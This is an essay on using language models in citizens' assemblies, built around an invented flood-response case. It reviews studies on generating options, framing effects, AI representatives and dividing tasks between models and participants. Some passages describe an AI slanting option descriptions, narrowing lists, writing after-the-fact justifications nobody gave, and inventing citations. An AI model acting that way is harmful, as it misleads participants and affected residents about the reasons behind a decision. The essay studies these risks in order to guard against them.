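# Designing AI-assisted deliberation: widening the options while people keep the weighing of reasons

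## What deliberation is, and how a model can change its options or its reasons

Deliberation is the exchange and weighing of reasons within a group before it decides. Mansbridge, in *Deliberation and Development* (2015), gives a minimal definition in which people communicate with one another, weighing and reflecting on their preferences, values and interests in a matter of common concern. She counts deliberation, voting and bargaining as the three ways a democratic society makes decisions. Voting adds up people's existing preferences and bargaining trades them off, while deliberation may change what people want. The Scottish Government's *Participation A-Z D is for deliberation* (2024) describes deliberation in practice as seeking evidence, evaluating alternatives, giving and taking public reasons, re-examining preferences and looking for agreement.

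Public bodies have begun to use language models, AI systems that write and analyse text on request, to help with this work. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI-enabled analysis helped Fort Collins, Colorado, deal with more than 4,000 long written responses on a contested land-use question. A model can also propose courses of action that nobody in the room had thought of, which could help a group a good deal. It can also write arguments for whichever option the group seems to prefer, but this may undermine what gives the group's decision its authority.

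### How a citizens' assembly runs

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Most have between 50 and 150 members, according to *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Organisers invite people at random and then select among those who accept, so that the group resembles the wider population in age, gender, ethnicity and social background. First, experts, stakeholders and advocates present evidence and answer questions. Members then deliberate in small groups and in full session, with facilitators who do not work for the body that commissioned the assembly. Finally, they reach conclusions, usually as recommendations that a government may reject. The Irish government, for instance, must explain why it rejects any recommendation. The 89 assemblies in an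 OECD database averaged 85 members and nine days of meetings, spread over 17 weeks.

In an invented case, a riverside district floods repeatedly, and the city council convenes an assembly of 40 residents to recommend a response. (Forty is small for an assembly and closer to the average for a citizens' jury, which is shorter.) The council offers two options: build a flood wall, or relocate the households nearest the river.

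It is normal for a council to set the question this way. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, regard dependence on sponsors and organising committees as the major weakness of citizens' assemblies. The sponsors and committees select the experts, set the priorities and control the pace of debate, and the members tend to accept the question as given. The 40 residents could spend several weekends conscientiously comparing a wall with relocation and never ask whether the city could do something else.

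### Why legitimacy is said to depend on reasons

Nobody elected the assembly's 40 members, so a resident who dislikes their recommendation may ask why it should carry any weight. Deliberative democrats, the political theorists who put deliberation at the centre of democracy, answer that a decision's legitimacy comes from the reasons behind it. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, call reason-giving the first and most important characteristic of deliberative democracy and set two standards for the reasons. The reasons should appeal to principles that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject, and the people who receive them must be able to understand them. If the assembly recommends relocation, "most of us preferred it" does not justify the decision to a family about to lose its house. Neither does a flood simulation that only engineers can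 read, although Gutmann and Thompson let citizens rely on experts who explain their conclusions intelligibly and whom citizens have some independent ground to trust.

They also want decisions to stay open to later challenge, and a stated reason gives opponents something to test. Their example is the Iraq war. The Bush administration had publicly given weapons of mass destruction as a reason for invading, so after the invasion critics could return to that claim and dispute the decision on the administration's own terms.

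The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who did much to revive the idea of deliberation, set a stricter standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, his discourse principle counts a norm as valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. This requires that nobody with a relevant contribution is left out, that participants have equal chances to contribute, that they mean what they say, and that they agree or disagree because of the strength of the reasons and not because of coercion or inducement. No real meeting satisfies all these conditions, so the principle is mainly useful for identifying violations that cast doubt on a result. A language model that writes persuasively makes it especially hard to ensure that people are responding to the strength of the reasons.

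Some theorists reject the whole approach. In *Less than meets the eye*, Saward (2000) disputes Joshua Cohen's claim that outcomes are legitimate only if they could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Saward replies that a majority vote has to settle the matter where views still conflict after discussion, and that voters can deliberate alone, by reading and thinking. He adds that nobody can say how far a real procedure may fall short of the ideal before its results stop being legitimate. This argument has force for whole democracies, but it does less to weaken the case for reasons in a citizens' assembly, which has no electorate behind it and usually no power to bind anyone. Without its reasons, the flood assembly would show only what 40 people think, which an opinion poll could show for less money.

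### Which options, and why this one

The assembly therefore has to work out which courses of action it will consider and why it prefers one of them. The courses it actually considers are its option set. Its justification consists of the considerations (values, facts and arguments for or against) on which it bases the decision and which it can give to those affected. The assembly can do well on either part and fail on the other. Its members might reason very carefully about the wall and relocation but overlook a much better third option, or they might have ten good options and pick one for reasons that no member would defend in public.

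Philosophers of science have long drawn a similar division, which Hans Reichenbach codified. Scientists come up with hypotheses in the "context of discovery" and test them in the "context of justification." Philosophers dispute whether the two can be kept apart, and Arabatzis argues in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery* that they cannot.

Habermas applied the terms to politics. In his model, as Revel and Pénigaud present it, the informal public sphere of cafés, unions, activism, opinion pieces and online posts is the context of discovery, where people explore issues without pressure to decide. Parliaments, courts and agencies form the context of justification. They turn public opinion into binding decisions and account for those decisions to citizens. Habermas (2006), in *Political Communication in Media Society*, describes three functions of deliberation that fit this model: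 to gather issues and information, to process them through arguments for and against, and to produce reasoned yes-or-no attitudes. He expects the public sphere to contribute mainly to the first.

Revel and Pénigaud assign AI a role in discovery. They discuss systems that collect people's open-ended views and synthesise them into a collective judgement, and they want citizens to treat the output as a compass that suggests directions, never as a binding decision. They give three main reasons. People cannot see how a model weighs what they tell it, so they cannot give informed consent to the result. A model bears no moral responsibility, so nobody can hold it to account. And current models readily produce plausible reasons for whatever someone asks them to justify, so those reasons are poor evidence of why a choice was right.

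Habermas distinguishes between two arenas, the public and the institutions. It is a further step to apply that distinction within a single assembly, separating the search for options from the reasons for choosing. The fit is imperfect because people in cafés come up with reasons as well as topics, but the caution still applies. A model intrudes much less when it makes a suggestion that the assembly can take up or drop than when it explains why the assembly chose as it did.

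### Why option sets are too small

Sometimes the list is short because somebody made it short. Fish, Gölz and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, point to the 2016 Brexit referendum, which they describe as a choice between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not select an intermediate arrangement, even if far more of them would have supported one. (The ballot paper said only "leave", without saying how, but that hardly weakens the point.)

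Some made-up numbers for the flood assembly show how a short list of options can mislead. The council's ballot offers only the wall and relocation, but a third option would be to raise the houses at risk and turn the lowest land into a park that can flood safely. Sixteen members rank the wall first, the park second and relocation last. Fourteen rank relocation first, then the park, then the wall. Ten rank the park first, then the wall, then relocation. The wall wins the council's ballot by 26 votes to 14, yet the park would beat the wall by 24 to 16 and relocation by 26 to 14. The park would still come last if members could vote only for their first choice, so a longer list still needs a sensible voting rule, though no rule can select an option that is missing from the list.

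People also overlook objectives when nobody restricts them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives they considered relevant on a master list of 28 and matched these against what they had written. Among the 62 students who completed the exercise properly, an average of 6.0 of the ticked objectives matched something on the student's own list, while 7.6 did not. Of these students, 71 per cent had missed at least one of the five objectives they themselves ranked highest.

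More time did not solve this problem. In another of their studies, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through, and still missed more than half. On a nine-point scale, they rated the missed objectives at 6.8 and the ones they had thought of at 7.4. Executives missed objectives too. When Keeney interviewed 12 of them about the aims of a new software company at Seagate, the disc-drive manufacturer, each named on average 36 per cent of the 39 objectives the group later agreed on. The combined list was much more complete than any one person's. That is encouraging for a body of 40, but members who all start from the council's two options may well miss the same objectives.

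People overlook options in the same way. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) found that people identified fewer than half of the alternatives open to them in important personal decisions, and that the ones they missed were on average just as good. Prompting people with objectives raised both the number and the quality of the alternatives they created. Forgetting an objective can therefore make someone overlook both options and reasons. A member who forgets that she cares about the district's primary school will not look for options that keep it open, and she will not count its closure against relocation.

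Designers should be cautious about building on these results, because Bond and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. It is also unclear why students ticked objectives on the master list. A student who ticks "personal growth potential" may be recognising something she has always cared about, or she may have got the idea from the list. Bond and colleagues address a related worry, that students ticked extra boxes to look thorough, by noting that the answers were anonymous and that students rated the added objectives as important. These points don't fully rule out the possibility that the list suggested those objectives. The research gives designers a good reason to offer prompts, but it doesn't establish how much prompts remind people of their values and how much they supply new ones.

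### Three ways a model can do harm

A language model seems an obvious source of prompts. Fish and colleagues argue that models can generate alternatives that nobody anticipated and that people who disagree may all accept. The same ability can damage a deliberation.

A model can narrow the list while seeming to widen it. The flood assembly asks for more options and receives twelve, but nine are ways of holding the river back, such as a higher wall, a glass-topped wall, an earth bank or a removable barrier. Many of these are near-duplicates, differing only in details that do not matter to the choice. The members feel they have looked everywhere, so they stop looking, and the resident who had wondered about a floodable park does not mention the idea. If many groups consult the same few models, their lists may also grow more alike, which is called homogenisation.

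A model can slant its descriptions of the options. Suppose it writes that the wall "protects a historic community" and that relocation "abandons 200 homes". It could just as accurately have written that relocation "moves 200 households out of danger". When wording changes what people choose even though the facts stay the same, psychologists call this a framing effect. The council's own leaflet could do this too, but residents know that the council has a position and may read the leaflet with that in mind. They are less likely to be wary of a summary from a tool that the organisers have introduced as neutral.

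Finally, a model can supply reasons for a decision that has already been made. The assembly votes for the wall. Some members wanted to keep neighbours together, some distrusted the council's promises of new housing, and a few were tired. A facilitator asks the model for a justification, and it writes a fluent page about cost per household and regional economic resilience, which nobody had mentioned. The members find it impressive and sign it. When the families downstream ask why the assembly chose a wall that may send more water their way, they receive an argument that played no part in the choice. Refuting it would not address what led the members to vote for the wall. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI in this way to rationalise a political outcome after the event.

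The result is a distorted justification, meaning one shaped by the tool's wording, selection or persuasion and not by the participants' own weighing of considerations. Signing a ready-made page is the clearest case, but slanted descriptions and a narrowed list can also distort a justification. Members who reject relocation because it "abandons" people are reasoning with the model's word, and members who defend the wall as the best of twelve options are relying on a comparison whose outcome the model had largely determined.

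People in an assembly routinely take reasons from experts and neighbours, and a reason does not become illegitimate because a model stated it first, but the members have to weigh it themselves. They can ask a hydrologist how she knows something, hear another hydrologist disagree, and hold her to what she said last week. If they question a model's argument as hard as that, reject the parts that fail, and can explain in their own words why the rest persuades them, the justification is theirs. The flood assembly did not meet this standard, because nobody questioned the page.

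## Deciding which tasks go to the model and which stay with participants

The flood assembly signed a page of reasons that nobody had weighed, partly because nobody had decided beforehand what the model was for. Organisers can prevent this by settling, before the first meeting, what the model may do at each stage. For the flood assembly, a workable division might be:

| Stage | The model may | The model may not | Why |
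|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Point out assumptions in the council's wording and suggest other wordings | Fix the question or rule a topic out | The question excludes many answers before anyone speaks |
| Generating options | Suggest measures, combinations and examples from other towns | Close the list or drop a member's idea | Members can throw out a bad suggestion but cannot choose an option they never see |
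| Gathering evidence | Find and translate documents, explain terms, sort members' questions for experts | Replace experts or affected residents as witnesses, or settle their disputes | Members can cross-examine a hydrologist and hold her to her answer |
| Condensing | Draft a first grouping of contributions, with links to the originals | Issue the summary as "what the group said" | Working out where the group stands is part of deliberating |
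| Describing | Draft descriptions for members and experts to correct | Have the last word on wording | Slanted wording can produce a framing effect |
| Weighing | Ask questions and point out objections nobody has answered | Score the options or recommend one | Members must weigh a reason before it counts as theirs |
| Voting | Explain the voting rule | Vote, or predict how an absent member would vote | People who lose need to see how they lost |
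| Stating reasons | Tidy or translate the members' own text and check it against the minutes | Add reasons that members did not give | Families losing their homes should hear the reasons that actually decided the matter |

The model may offer material to the members at every stage, and the members decide what to do with it. The model does more in the early stages, because a bad suggestion there wastes only five minutes.

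### Why the decisions stay with people

The case for keeping the model out of the vote is the simplest. Revel and Pénigaud argue that people cannot consent to a process they cannot see into, and that everyone must also be able to see that everyone else understands the rule. Unlike a show of hands, a model that reads 40 statements and announces the group's preferred option fails this test. They also worry that if people came to think of a model as wiser than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it. A model's account of what a group wants therefore becomes legitimate only when people who are free to reject it recognise it as their own view.

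Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, ask which democratic values each use of a model serves. They list six:

- equality, the equal standing of everyone who has a say
- authorisation, people's control over those who act for them
- participation, taking part in public life as a good in itself
- conciliation, giving losers a reason to accept the result
- transformation, changing one's preferences through meeting others
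- collective intelligence, reaching better decisions by pooling what people know

Lazar and Manuali then examine four uses of models. Summarising public comments could serve or damage all six values, depending on whether the summaries are accurate. Using a model to merge opinions into one position does badly on conciliation, because residents who lose to its synthesis cannot inspect the calculation or run it again, whereas after a majority vote they could see that they were outnumbered. Having a model represent people sacrifices participation and puts transformation at risk. Lazar and Manuali consider facilitation mostly harmless, but they think a shortage of facilitators is a smaller obstacle to deliberation than most people's unwillingness to spend their weekends on it.

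They also doubt that politics lacks options. They argue that open debate produces enough proposals, and that a statement written by a model may win wide approval only because it is vague. This is a fair challenge to any plan for generating options, but the flood assembly is not an open debate. The council gave it two choices, and the experiments on objectives and alternatives suggest that its members will miss many others. Still, someone in the district, perhaps an angling club or a landscape architect, may have proposed a floodable park years ago, so the organisers should ask local people before they ask a model.

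*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues), a July 2026 paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, considers how AI affects participants as well as the decision. It argues that assemblies exercise seven capacities that weaken without practice. For each one, it separates uses of AI that build the capacity from uses that replace it.

| Capacity | A use that builds it | A use that replaces it |
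|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection: examining one's own values | Questions that ask a member to spell out her values and where they conflict | A chatbot that infers her position from demographic data |
| Reasoning: testing evidence and expertise | Turning a dense information pack into a podcast or video | Weighing the competing claims for her |
| Dialogue: listening and giving reasons | Live translation | Drafting her contribution |
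| Vulnerability: sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Flagging a strong objection that the group has passed over | Softening harsh words before they reach the listener |
| Collaboration: reaching a shared judgement | A first summary for the group to revise | A finished summary of what the group thinks |
| Imagination: picturing alternatives concretely | A searchable collection of what others have tried | Asking the model what the future could look like |
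| Facilitation: guiding a discussion | Private prompts to a novice facilitator | A moderator that decides who speaks and when |

The distinction comes from the scientist David Krakauer, and in principle anyone can test it by taking the tool away. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still do it without one, so the abacus builds their ability. Chwalisz and colleagues admit that few deliberation tools have been tested this way, so most of their classifications are educated guesses. One of the four authors also co-founded Dembrane, whose software supplies several of the favourable examples.

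They accept some automation. Automating transcription and translation takes almost nothing away from participants. A first summary does some of their work, but they can still question it, so the trade-off may be worthwhile. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each member received a summary in her own language that a facilitator had reviewed. But if a model does all the work of making sense of a discussion, participants no longer do what made the meeting a deliberation.

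They say the hard case is a tool that produces a better recommendation, which participants understand but could not have reached alone, and they leave it unresolved. An assembly deciding whether people keep their houses should probably accept losing some practice at imagining options to get a much better one. The decision matters more to the families near the river than whether the 40 members improve that skill.

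On imagination, Chwalisz and colleagues warn that a tool which returns three "scenario options" is "closer to an oracle than a thesaurus". They expect such options to fall far short of what people might propose without AI, but offer no evidence for this. A stronger reason for the warning is that three polished scenarios look like the complete range of choices, as the council's two did, and encourage members to pick one. A collection of measures that other river towns have tried leaves more of the inventing to the members.

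### Whether suggesting can be separated from judging

The main objection to this division is that a model cannot suggest an option without judging it. Suppose the flood assembly asks for ways to deal with flooding, and the model returns ten of the hundreds it could have produced. That selection reflects some view of what is relevant, affordable and politically respectable. If the model leaves out "build nothing and insure the households", it has done some of the weighing before the members begin.

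Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, makes much the same point about advice in general. He argues that good advice takes more than accuracy, because any adviser has to put some views ahead of others and frame the message for a lay audience, and doing so brings in values. A company that builds a model can therefore pass its values to a community through what looks like a technical service, a danger he calls value imposition. A list of flood measures could do this even if every item on it were correct.

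The objection is right that listing options involves judgement, but that is true for anyone who suggests them. The council was judging when it offered a wall and relocation, and a hydrologist judges when she lists the measures she thinks worth modelling. The division of tasks therefore has to depend on who has the authority to decide and whether the list can be revised. A model's judgement in listing an option binds nobody, provided that members can add, reject and reword options, just as a meeting can change the agenda a clerk has drafted.

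This reply is weak in one respect, because members can strike out options they see but cannot consider one that neither they nor the model mentioned. Organisers can reduce this risk by drawing on other sources, such as residents' submissions and independent experts, and by keeping the list open until late in the process.

A right to revise may also go unused. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and they receive a weekly email highlighting an action worth checking. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been happy with what their agent wrote, but nobody can distinguish them from users who never looked.

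Members in a room together will probably check more than people who receive an email, but the flood assembly still should not treat silence as approval. It could add a suggestion from the model to the list only after one member proposes it in her own words and another seconds it. Twelve suggestions at five minutes each would take an hour, which fits into several weekends of meetings, and there is little reason to list an option that nobody is willing to propose.

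### The case for delegating more

Some researchers think models should do much more than the table allows. Špecián considers replacing human expert advisers with models altogether. In the assembly he imagines, several hundred elected representatives consult models instead of experts, then deliberate and vote themselves. Experts are scarce, often hard to follow, and rarely stray outside their own discipline. A model answers immediately in plain language and can take questions from every member at the same time. Because each member can ask her own questions, members may form their views more independently than if they all heard the same testimony.

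Špecián expects deliberation to catch many of the model's mistakes and voting to cancel much of the rest, since random errors tend to offset one another. Voting does this only if the errors are independent. If all 40 members ask the same model whether a wall will raise the water downstream, and it gets the answer wrong, they will all share the error. He suggests consulting several models and having them write dissenting opinions. That should help, although the Habermolt data give some reason for doubt. Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider mix of models, wrote opinions that were roughly as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents.

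An assembly that followed Špecián would gain speed and access but lose witnesses who can answer for what they say. It may be able to have both by combining human experts with models. Špecián leaves such combinations out of his analysis to keep the question simple, but they are the obvious arrangement for a real assembly. Members could use a model to understand the hydrologist's report and prepare harder questions for her.

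AI representatives go further and stand in for participants. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join debates without her, write an opinion in her name and rank the statements proposed to represent the group. This lets her have a voice in far more debates than she could attend.

A participant who lets an agent write her opinion may give up her own view. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each debate were, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may already hold more distinctive views. Still, the most likely explanation is that an agent uses the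 model's default opinion where it lacks information about its user. If 40 such agents agreed on a flood wall, their agreement might be little evidence of what the residents think.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which 746 people in the United States helped divide budgets among AI-safety priorities. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, being interviewed by an agent that then represented them, and being interviewed by a single model that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation and 6.1 for the single model. People rated direct discussion and representation about equally on procedural fairness.

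Participants' own budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part directly and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is statistically significant but small, so being represented by an agent may not stop people changing their minds as completely as Lazar and Manuali fear. However, these participants were rating the discussion as it unfolded, and someone whose agent sits in fifty debates will not be following along. The study also did not include a condition where people deliberated with each other, so it cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

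A separate experiment by Anthis and colleagues, with nearly 6,000 simulated deliberations, raises a more serious problem. Agents pulled the group's budget closer to their own side's preference when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. Telling them to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Talkative and stubborn people get their way in human meetings too, but a facilitator can notice and step in. With agents, people who had learned to write better instructions would have the advantage.

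*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) proposes delegating much of the facilitation to a model and leaving the judging to people. Assemblies stay small because they need trained facilitators, venues and careful recruitment. The authors argue that a model can prompt people to reflect, group thousands of contributions and moderate discussion, so that each extra participant requires computing time but very little staff time. They say the system should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and add to what citizens do without replacing it. They therefore prefer AI that finds agreement among positions people have already written over AI that generates a statement of agreement. They concede that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that such systems work reliably elsewhere.

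Their proposal would reach more people, especially shift workers and people who don't speak the majority language. But it would lose some of what happens when people meet in person, which Lazar and Manuali suspect is what makes them willing to compromise. Enríquez and colleagues answer that well-designed online discussions can do about as well, and that most people would otherwise have no part in deliberation. The flood assembly's 40 members already meet, so they would gain little, but an online discussion could bring the ideas and objections of the district's other households to the assembly.

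Enríquez and colleagues also advise designers to have a model offer several options, because people tend to anchor on a single recommendation. This advice is in tension with DemocracyNext's warning about three scenarios, but a designer can follow both by offering several suggestions and leaving the list visibly unfinished.

### Offering answers or building on people's reasons

The form of the help matters too. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants built on a language model. RecommendAI looked at a person's current choices and recommended changes. ExtendAI first asked the person to write down what she planned to do and why, then inserted its comments into her text in bold.

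The 21 participants put together a diversified portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform, investing for a fairly cautious 40-year-old with a horizon of about ten years. Everyone used both assistants. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. ExtendAI fitted better into their own thinking, helped them reflect on their reasoning and led to slightly better portfolios. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred overall.

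Results from twenty-one people choosing investments on their own don't establish how a group should decide about flooding, but the pattern is plausible and matches the division in the table. While the assembly is still looking for options, it needs new ideas, so a tool that makes suggestions is useful. Once members are comparing the wall with the park, a tool that starts from what they have written would be more helpful.

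ExtendAI is not neutral either, since each comment it inserts can bring in a consideration the person had not raised. The bold type helps by showing her which words came from the model, and she can delete any she does not accept.

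## Collecting participants' ideas first and then generating more

The flood assembly has agreed on what the model may do, but its list of options still contains only the council's wall and relocation. The assembly can expand the list in five steps, using the model only in the fourth.

1. Members write down ideas alone and in silence.
2. The group pools the ideas, with no names attached.
3. The group lists its objectives, meaning what it wants any solution to achieve.
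4. The model adds options.
5. Members see everything collected so far and add more.

### Why members write first, and alone

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, believed that people think up more ideas together than separately. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research that found the opposite. In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe identified a primary cause, production blocking. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others struggle to come up with ideas while they listen. In an hour-long full session, each of the 40 members gets 90 seconds to speak, but if they write for ten minutes instead, they can all think the whole time.

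Besides production blocking, a paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) lists social loafing, where people make less effort because they are in a group, and social inhibition, where they hold back in front of others. Status makes these problems worse. If a retired engineer opens the discussion by praising the wall, the people at his table will probably spend the next half hour talking about walls.

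The nominal group technique, developed by André Delbecq and his colleagues, deals with these problems by separating writing from talking. Members write silently, take turns reading out one idea each, discuss the ideas to clarify them, and then rank them privately. The technique is called "nominal" because members are a group in name only while they write. The flood assembly needs only the first part for now, since it will not vote for weeks. Chen and colleagues tried the technique on AI agents writing research proposals and found that agents that wrote before seeing each other's work began with the most varied ideas. This is weak evidence about people, but it fits the older research.

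Another reason for participants to write before consulting the model is that reading its ideas can dominate their memory and block others they would otherwise have thought of (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026, *Innovating with Generative AI*). People may also think less when they have a model's help. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of programmers, those with a model's help worked out possible approaches less often and for less time than those without it.

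People often prefer this order too. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people, some in teams with an AI tool, listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. One participant reported that nobody in her team wanted to use the tool until they had come up with their own ideas. Fewer than a quarter of ideas came directly from the AI. An earlier version of the tool posted ideas unprompted every few minutes, but people found this intrusive and patronising and asked for hints instead.

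The tool did help teams assessing a chatbot companion, who produced 48 per cent more items with it. Raters found the items more plausible, though not much more original. The tool helped much less with a system for allocating donor kidneys, which required specialist knowledge. Flooding probably falls somewhere between the two. Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without the tool, but they did not compare teams that used it first with teams that used it last. The case for writing first therefore rests mainly on how memory works and on what participants say they want.

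De Freitas and colleagues themselves recommend a different order, in which people develop ideas privately with a model and then add them to an anonymous pool, partly because people will tell a model things they would not say in a meeting. This suits a company whose junior staff are afraid of their managers. In the flood assembly, though, it would mean 40 people consulting the same model before writing down any ideas of their own, and unsigned cards offer much of the same protection. A member who is stuck can still have a hint. In the experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote an idea unaided, and one version of the chatbot then gave them background knowledge and an analogy to work from.

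### Pooling the ideas and listing objectives

Facilitators collect the cards, type them up in one format and display them all. They merge only exact repeats at this stage. Members may ask what a card means but not whether it is any good, because status starts to matter again as soon as people judge ideas in front of each other.

Suppose the 40 members write 110 cards. Most are about the wall, relocation or the state of the drains, but members also propose three new courses of action: raising the houses at risk and turning the lowest land into a floodable park; fitting every house with flood doors and valves; and clearing the culvert and dredging the river.

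Members then work alone again to write down what they want a solution to protect, and the group combines their lists. As the business students and the Seagate executives showed, individuals miss many of their own objectives, and a combined list is much fuller. Facilitators can also point to a card and ask why its author might want it. Someone who wrote "keep the bus route open" may be concerned about reaching the hospital. The flood assembly now has seven objectives: nobody drowns, neighbours stay together, the primary school stays open, tenants do not lose out, no extra water goes downstream, families can afford repairs, and the council can afford the scheme.

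The model should not be used in this step, because its prompts might give people new values instead of reminding them of their own. This matters because these objectives will shape what the model is asked to look for and how members later compare the options.

### Asking the model for precedents, objectives and variations

The facilitator gives the model the pooled ideas and asks it not to repeat them. Govers and colleagues' tool did this, and they limited its suggestions to 10 to 15 words because earlier ones had been much longer than the participants' notes. A general request for "more options" tends to produce similar suggestions, so it's better to make several specific requests.

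One way to generate more options is to search for precedents. The facilitator might ask which towns on flood plains have done something other than build a wall or move people out, what each town did, what went wrong, and where it was documented. For the flood assembly, this produces the idea of paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood. The search will favour places that publish a lot in widely read languages, and projects that people were proud enough to write up. The model can also describe things that a town never did. Chwalisz and colleagues favour using AI to look up what others have tried, but warn that current models still make up citations.

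Bjarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch (2024) report the best available test of this method in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence*. Their toolkit, Policy Synth, searches the web for solutions to a problem, removes duplicates and unworkable ideas, then repeatedly combines and ranks the rest. They compared its output with recommendations from expert meetings on threats to American elections. Policy Synth fully matched 8 of the experts' 14 recommendations on misuse of the courts and 10 of 13 on election violence. It also produced ideas the experts had missed, such as mental health support for election workers.

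This study did measure the options, but GPT-4 judged the matches, and it was lenient. It counted a proposal to lobby for laws against groundless lawsuits as a full match for a recommendation that professional bodies discipline the lawyers who bring them. Matching the experts also doesn't show that the additional ideas were good. Other work has not measured the options. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (Sousa, Machado and Vaz, 2025) proposes a chatbot for participatory budgeting in São Paulo, where residents suggest and vote on projects for part of the city's budget. The chatbot would tell residents what people in other districts had proposed. The paper calls for pilots and has no results on whether the proposals would improve.

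The facilitator can also ask the model for options that serve one objective at a time, such as three ways to keep the primary school open during a flood, ignoring everything else. Siebert and Keeney found that prompts of this kind help people think of more and better alternatives, so they are reasonable to try on a model. In the flood assembly, the prompt about the school produces a short ring wall around the school and the streets beside it, and the prompt about repairs produces a shared insurance fund with no building work.

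Options that serve a single objective are often lopsided or vague. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations on Chinese social security from human researchers and two models. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations typically cost more and were harder to carry out than the researchers', while GPT-4o's were vaguer and weaker. Newer models are more capable than both, but it still makes sense to ask of each option who would do the work, where, and roughly at what cost, which would rule out options like "Strengthen the school's resilience".

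Another method is to change one feature of an existing option, such as who pays, who moves, when it happens or whether it is compulsory. For example, the council's relocation plan moves everyone at once, but a version with different timing could have the council buy each house when its owner chooses to sell. When this method fails, it usually produces a near-duplicate, such as the same wall in a different material. A quick test is to ask whether anyone who rejected the original might accept the new version. Someone who hates forced moves might well accept voluntary sales, but very few people who object to walls will accept one with a glass top.

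### Speaking for people who are not in the room

The model can also suggest who is missing from the discussion and what they might want. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for policymakers. The system lists the affected groups and creates an AI agent for each, with a demographic identity and a set of values. The agents then make proposals and object to one another's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes it. Finally, the system reports what each position would mean under several value systems.

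KITA AI treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting, whereas most systems of this kind push the agents towards a single answer. This helps with finding options, because a persistent disagreement often points to something missing from all the proposals. Suppose an agent speaking for owners welcomes the council's offer to buy houses and an agent speaking for tenants rejects it, because the money would go to landlords. The offer doesn't give tenants anywhere to live, so the model suggests building rented homes on higher ground before anyone has to move.

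The first step matters most because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note, the system cannot later recover the views of a group that was left out. Members should therefore check the list of groups before the agents start. If it omits the farmers downstream, nobody will speak for them. The paper describes the system and how people can use it, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting options are better.

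In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried a simpler tool in a real assembly, where 19 students were discussing how to make their campus more sustainable. The tool transcribed half an hour of conversation, then described three absent stakeholders and what each might say. Students reported that it raised perspectives they had missed, but they found some of its output too general. Questions about the cost to small businesses reached the final list for an expert panel. The study measured the students' impressions and the questions they asked, with no comparison group, so it does not show whether such a tool leads to better options.

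One student warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and there is good evidence for that worry. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 simulated Koreans questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, their answers differed from real people's by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a policy more than another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction only 49 times. Many agents changed their minds during discussion, but in five of six models they ended up with nearly the same views even when they could not see what the others had said. Agents built from the records of real participants in a 2017 poll on two nuclear reactors did no better at reproducing those participants' views.

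Jang and colleagues conclude that such simulations may be useful for bringing out arguments, though not for showing what a public thinks. Even an accurate simulation could not replace testimony. A tenant can tell the assembly that her landlord left the walls damp for a year after the last flood, and members can ask her about it, whereas an agent's identical account would describe something that never happened. Chwalisz and colleagues point to the Irish assembly on abortion, where hearing from people whose lives the law had affected was among the most consequential moments. They doubt that a model could have had a similar effect.

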